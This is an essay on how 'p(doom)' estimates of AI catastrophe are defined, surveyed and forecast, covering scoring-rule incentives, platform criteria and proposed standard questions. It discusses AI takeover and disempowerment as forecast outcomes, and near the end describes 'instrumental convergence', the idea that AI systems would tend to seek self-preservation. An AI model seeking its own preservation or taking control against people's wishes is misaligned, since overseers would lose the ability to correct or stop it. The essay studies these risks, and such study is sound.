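| Case | Metaculus: 10% fall | Metaculus: AI is the cause | AIRO: AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed virus kills two billion | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Births slowly stop | Not for decades | Unclear | No |
| AI takes control and nobody dies | No | – | No |
| 2% extra deaths a year for twenty years | No | – | Unclear |

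### Why extinction questions reward the wrong answer

Platforms usually encourage honest forecasts with a scoring rule. Under a common one, someone who reports probability r scores ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. For someone whose real belief is p, the expected score is:

p × ln r + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r)

The expected score is highest when r = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But nobody would be alive to receive a score after extinction. For a forecaster who cares only about the score, the first term therefore disappears, and the remaining term is highest at r = 0, whatever p is.

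A commenter on Metaculus made this point half in jest, recommending the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100. Another forum user replied that the incentive is negligible over such a long period. A third estimated a chance of around 1 in 10,000 that Metaculus will still exist in 2100 and the forecaster will be alive and still care about the points. Even a slight wish to be accurate would outweigh such a small incentive. The incentive could matter more for questions about 2030.

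Markets have a similar problem, and it affects more than extinction. Let q be the chance that a trader who bet on a disaster couldn't use the winnings if it happened. The highest price that a self-interested trader should pay for a bet that returns 1 is:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For a disaster that the trader considers 20% likely, this gives:

| Chance that winnings would be useless (q) | Highest price |
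|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

A disaster that killed exactly 10% of people would therefore distort the price only slightly if the survivors could still spend their money. But a commenter on *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* suspected that the Manifold market underestimated the probability of nuclear war and AI disasters even with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, because either might well go on to kill billions.

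Prices can also stay too high. If a market prices extinction by 2030 at 5%, a bet against it costs 95 cents and pays a dollar about four years later. That is a return of 1.3% a year, so traders may not bother to correct the price.

### Attempts to fix the incentive

One solution is to end the question early. Eliezer Yudkowsky created a Manifold question about AI wiping out humanity before 2030 that will be cancelled in 2027, so traders can profit only by predicting how its price will move. At one point its price was 13%, compared with 5% for a similar question without the early cancellation. The different incentive may explain the gap, but people who share Yudkowsky's views may also have been more likely to find his question. Its traders are betting on other people's future opinions, which could be wrong.

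Metaculus (2018) similarly asked whether its own forecasts will still show AI as a global catastrophic risk by 2040. In December 2024 the forecast was 85%. Forecasters can expect to see the result, but it will measure opinion in 2040, not how dangerous AI is. The reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament had the same weakness.

*If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is meant to resolve through a poll of experts in 2100, possibly including superintelligences, on how high an estimate of AI risk was justified in 2023. The market's estimate of their answer was 38%. Because the question assumes survival, traders don't lose out by taking extinction seriously. But survival is also evidence that the risk was low, which could lower the experts' answers. Suppose it was equally likely in 2023 that AI was harmless or that it carried an 80% risk of extinction. The correct estimate was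 then 40%, but only one in six surviving worlds would be of the dangerous kind. If experts had since learned which kind of world they lived in and based their answers on that, they would say 0% or 80%, which averages about 13% across the surviving worlds.

AIRO's models have no winnings to lose, so the incentive doesn't affect them directly, but they may repeat biased human forecasts they find online.

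### What the lower steps reveal

Harford points out that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. He thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses, which people can observe.

A higher step can't be more likely than a lower step that includes it, but this is the only strict connection between them, and it sets only a loose limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

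If the probability fell by the same proportion with each tenfold rise in deaths, the experts' two figures would imply a fall of about 38% per step. One more step, from about 800 million deaths to everyone, would then give extinction a probability of about 1.2%. But this extrapolation assumes that small and large disasters come from the same processes. Forecasters mostly expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and it could qualify through financial damage alone. A power failure that costs $100 billion is weak evidence about whether AI systems would try to take over.

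Smaller disasters could make the largest ones less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. A higher forecast for smaller death tolls could therefore mean that the largest disasters are more likely too, or that they are less likely because the smaller ones would serve as warnings.

LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, which was higher than the experts' estimate. But in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimates for AI catastrophe were far below the experts'. LEAP and the tournament had different participants, but a person can expect many AI accidents without expecting a global catastrophe.

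Questions about what AI can do may be more informative than questions about early damage. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Forecasts for 2030 from AIRO's models were 1.42 times as high on the assumption that the best AI system's score in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of the models' predictions. An increase of that size would raise the overall figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The score will be known within months.

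In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for such indicators systematically by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They produced 75 questions, chosen for how much the answers would change a person's estimate of extinction by AI before 2100. These questions were about nine times as informative as those on existing platforms. Even good indicators may leave most of a disagreement unresolved, however. In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer to one of the best questions about 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the skeptical and concerned groups.

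A good record on ordinary questions is also limited evidence of skill at forecasting the highest death tolls. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds, including conditional ones. Human superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most.

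## Proposals for standard questions and the objections to them

People who exchange p(doom)s in conversation, unlike forecasting platforms, are under no pressure to define their outcomes. Several writers have proposed ways to make the numbers clearer or to replace them.

### Dropping the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King urges people who are trying to reduce the risk to avoid the term entirely. He thinks it is ambiguous and persuades nobody. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI may kill everyone odd, so they tend to reject the two together. Some people who are worried about AI also use a high number to show that they belong to the group, and their opponents dismiss the whole group as "doomers". King suggests describing the exact class of events to anyone who understands probability, and saying something like "It's risky" to everyone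 else.

Paul Christiano replied that it is usually better to talk directly about extinction, AI takeover or whatever outcome is under discussion. Another commenter gave an example of how the word "doom" can cause confusion. Alice thinks AI will very probably disempower humanity but isn't especially worried that it will kill everyone, and she reports a p(doom) of 90%. Bob expects the same future but uses "doom" to mean extinction, so he reports 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely.

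Others on LessWrong want people to "taboo" the word "doom", a rationalist term for saying what they mean without using the word. They point out that two people who give the same probability may fear very different things, such as AI that kills everyone for raw materials and AI that slowly sidelines people while they go on living good lives. Preventing these would probably take different measures. "The probability of doom" could also mean either the chance that the outcome happens or the chance that it is already unavoidable.

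Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes the term, although most published lists include his own estimate. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he argued that a useful estimate depends on what people do, that the same number can come from very different views of how AI works, and that forcing an intuition into a percentage may distort it. He also said that most people have no training in giving probabilities and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

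Readers pointed out that this question leaves unclear who would carry out the policy, and whether the remaining risk would have to be 10%, 1% or zero. Another problem is that if either of two policies would be enough, neither is necessary. One reader proposed asking for a policy after which preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilization's top priority. This is clearer, but the answer then depends on how bad its other problems are.

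### Keeping the number and adding the details

A milder proposal is to keep giving probabilities but always state the outcome, date and condition, which can be done briefly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses one sentence near the start of a long essay to define "x-risk" as human extinction from AI (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). His definition covers the outcome and the cause but not the date. A chart can include more detail, as in Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, where the shape of each marker indicates what the person counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions. People who never gave a number appear in a separate band with their own words.

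The post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends giving at least two probabilities: one for doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and one for doom overall. The overall figure also depends on how competently humanity will act. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could be much too high, and people would keep mistaking it for a forecast. People have already mistaken Marcus Williams's conditional figure of 70% for a forecast.

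Others would split "doom" into several outcomes. One LessWrong reader suggested four categories, based on whether humans go extinct and whether the future still achieves much of value. These would distinguish an extinction that leaves the universe lifeless from one that leaves worthwhile machine successors. Christiano and Scott Alexander already publish several estimates each. Another reader had met people who gave 45% for doom, 20% for extinction and 50% for takeover. Someone who heard only the 45% would probably misjudge the other two.

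The main argument for one shared question is that estimates are hard to compare when every survey divides the outcomes differently. Metaculus and AIRO already repeat fixed questions about deaths. If the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 had been asked exactly the same question as the AI researchers, nobody would need to guess how much of the gap between 25% and 5% came from the wording. The shared question would have to be short. Rob Bensinger's 2023 chart covered many more aspects of people's views than his two survey questions did, but the post about Yudkowsky's thread describes the chart as too complex to repeat regularly.

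### A poll on what counts as doom

In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 readers picked the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The scale ran from catastrophic suffering, through extinction and a thousand people kept alive forever in a space station, to a future in which everyone gains but inequality grows. About 80% of the respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

The organizer, who disagreed with the majority, gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life if AGI arrives, and a 60% chance of disempowerment without such a catastrophe. They counted even a bloodless takeover as doom if it stopped people from settling space, although human welfare would rise rapidly. Their p(doom) was therefore about 75% by their own definition and about 15% by the majority's.

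The definition also affects how much risk seems acceptable. The organizer would have considered developing AGI acceptable with a p(doom) of up to almost 80%, largely because most of what they counted as doom was fairly pleasant. The median respondent's limit was 1%, though only five to seven people answered that question.

The poll is weak evidence of how most people use the word. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%, and they were volunteers from one forum, probably with a few from LessWrong. They also had to accept the organizer's ranking of the scenarios. One commenter rejected the middle of the scale, arguing that humans without power would end up dead. For someone with that view, it hardly matters whether "doom" includes disempowerment. The poll does show that people disagree about what p(doom) means even within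 a small community that often talks about it.

### Mixed definitions in an economic model

Unclear definitions can also get into calculations. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and calculate:

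p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that an initially well-aligned system fails to correct its goals when they later go wrong. Setting all four to 50% gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

A footnote says that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, but the formula covers extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner then choose values of p₁ to p₄ that roughly reproduce public figures' estimates. They stress that these values are their own illustrations, but the estimates they are trying to match don't all measure what the formula does:

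| Estimate in the paper | What the person or group estimated | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | Catastrophe, including deliberate misuse of AI | The model leaves out misuse |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | The formula adds disempowerment |
| Paul Christiano, about 50% | A ruined future from any cause soon after powerful AI (46%) | His figure for AI takeover was 22% |
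| Toby Ord, one in six | Existential catastrophe from all causes | The paper calls it extinction |

Growiec and Prettner reach 0.38% by assuming only a 20% chance that such AI arrives. But the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project, most of them superforecasters, expected powerful AI by 2100 and mainly doubted that it would cause a catastrophe.

Most of the estimates come from PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. The note under the economists' table cites the list without repeating the warning.

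Their main conclusion, that the world invests too little in AI safety, doesn't depend on the table, because they find that even a low risk would justify substantial spending. The mismatch would matter if someone put a public figure's estimate into the paper's basic welfare formula, which counts value only for as long as humanity survives. Suppose a p(doom) of 20% consists of 5% for extinction and 15% for disempowerment that reduces people's welfare by 40%. The expected loss is 5% + (15% × 40%) = 11%, but treating the whole 20% as extinction would nearly double it.

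### Objections to a standard definition

Questions that count deaths miss a takeover that kills nobody. This is a serious problem for forecasting platforms but a smaller one for surveys, which don't have to determine whether the outcome occurred. A survey only needs a specific outcome that respondents understand in the same way. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the title phrase, which comes from Samuel Marks's post, by asking what could be similarly bad to human extinction. A platform could include disempowerment by appointing a panel of judges, though it would still be hard to confirm that the disempowerment was permanent.

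Fixing a definition of doom can also mean taking a side in an ethical dispute. Most of the forum's respondents would disagree with a definition that includes all disempowerment, while people who follow Bostrom would object to leaving it out. The best answer is to remove the word "doom" from the question and ask what happens to people, so that readers can decide which outcomes are terrible. Some judgment is still needed, for example about whose wishes count when AI takes control "against human wishes".

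The objection that many people have no stable number to report is harder to answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that precise estimates need either similar past events or a reliable theory, and that forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither. An insurer can study past car accidents, and an astronomer can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. They call the AI estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because nothing comparable supports them. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem, because showing that someone exaggerates tiny risks would take an impractical number of forecasts.

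Better wording can't make up for the missing evidence, but a survey can at least show how uncertain the estimates are by accepting a range or "no estimate" as an answer, and by asking some people again a month later. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a number because he wasn't confident in it, and a form that required a percentage would have misrepresented him. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as research but object to governments using the results to justify costly restrictions, since governments owe the public an explanation that a guess can't provide.

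Long definitions also tend to get lost in reporting. Evan Hubinger specified only an outcome and a period, and several reports still changed the period. Soon afterwards, the programmer Armin Ronacher looked up Dario Amodei's 10–25% on Wikipedia and described it as the probability of "something bad happening" (Ronacher, 2026, *P(doom)*). The most practical answer is to put the outcome and the date in the name of the estimate. "AI extinction by 2100" is still short, and a calendar year is harder to confuse than "the next decade".

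### Whether exchanging numbers helps at all

Tim Harford doubts that better definitions would make p(doom) a good way to begin a conversation about AI. He compares many predictions to snack food, good for small talk or getting attention but not very nourishing. He also thinks attention to AI doom can distract from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether laptops and game consoles would supply it.

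That example is a good argument against giving only a total, but a weaker one against giving separate estimates for extinction, takeover and misuse, which at least describe different futures. *In partial defence of p(doom)* replies that the number is useful because it leads people to ask "why?", but it also says that people who know the basic arguments should discuss other things, such as how the world might survive.

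The host of the interview series Doom Debates makes a stronger case for asking. More than a third of the guests reject the range of 10–90%, either by giving a very low number or by disputing the use of probabilities. The physicist Max Tegmark answered above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball below 0.1%, which the host thinks explains much of their disagreement about policy. A rough question may be enough to reveal differences that large, and so might one that doesn't ask for a number, such as whether guests expect AI to kill everyone within a few decades.

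In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the concept of a "probability of doom" is itself misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He became frustrated after hearing people at AI companies talk about this probability fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect on it. He calls the concept a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using it can lead to mistakes, and thinks its main use is marketing.

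One reader replied that people sensibly ask whether their side will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, though both depend heavily on what people do. This shows that such probabilities can be meaningful, but it doesn't address Nielsen's worry about fatalism. Separate estimates with and without a serious preventive effort address that worry more directly, because the difference between them shows how much the person giving them thinks choices matter.

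### How much disagreement would remain

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence about what a shared definition can and can't do. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, and defined AGI for all of them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

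| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

"Catastrophic" had no fixed meaning in the survey, so different definitions could explain part of the gap in the first row. They can't explain the gaps in the other two rows, which concern what AI will be like and whether people can control it. Field found that beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

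He suspects that some skeptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But familiarity with that idea had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because worried people read about safety, rather than because reading about it makes people worry. Respondents who read a short passage about AI risk during the survey hardly changed their minds.

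The survey is small, with a response rate of about 10%. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program. But the 2023 AI Impacts survey and the 2022 tournament, both larger, also found wide disagreement among respondents who were asked identically worded questions.

A shared definition would therefore remove misunderstandings like Alice and Bob's but probably leave most of the disagreement among experts. It could also help experts find the source of that disagreement. One tournament participant found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined p(doom), but learned from the argument that the main dispute was whether AI would transform the world this century.

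### Four sample questions

A short survey could combine most of the proposals in four questions:

| Name for reporting | Question |
|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | What is the probability that fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive at the end of 2100, because of something that would not have happened without AI? |
| AI rule by 2100 | What is the probability that, at the end of 2100, at least 5,000 humans will be alive but AI systems will control the world against most people's wishes, with no realistic way for people to regain control? |
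| AI better than all workers by 2100 | What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? |
| AI extinction or rule by 2100, without extra effort | Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, people do no more to prevent these outcomes than they do today. What is the probability of AI extinction or AI rule by 2100? |

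The extinction question requires the fewest ethical judgments, and its threshold of 5,000 matches the one in the 2022 tournament. It covers misuse as well as AI acting on its own because, as Nielsen argued in a later talk, many people dismiss existential risk after finding a rogue superintelligence implausible. They may not have considered a cult that uses AI to design a virus, a danger that a question about rogue AI alone would exclude.

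The question about AI rule would show that Alice and Bob agree. It excludes extinction, so a person's answers to the first two questions can be added together. It specifies "against most people's wishes" because people might willingly hand over control. Some respondents would still not consider AI rule a catastrophe, but they could say how likely it is without calling it doom.

The third question separates beliefs about the arrival of HLMI from beliefs about its danger. If someone answers 4%, 8% and 60% to the first three questions, and thinks all the risk comes from HLMI, the implied risk if it arrives is 20%.

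The last question follows from Yudkowsky's and Nielsen's point that the risk depends on what people do. The phrase "than they do today" fixes the level of effort, which "business as usual" leaves unclear. The words "for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is" should discourage respondents from treating the lack of effort as a sign that the danger is small. If the person whose first two answers add up to 12% answers 30% here, they expect that extra effort will prevent much of the risk.

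The set of questions leaves out disasters that kill billions but allow a recovery, which Metaculus and AIRO already cover. It also leaves out how much of the future's value each outcome would lose, so that readers can apply their own ethics. Respondents could see each answer as both a percentage and odds before confirming it. In the first survey to use the set, a random half of the respondents could answer AI Impacts' general question instead, which would show how the new figures compare with the old ones.
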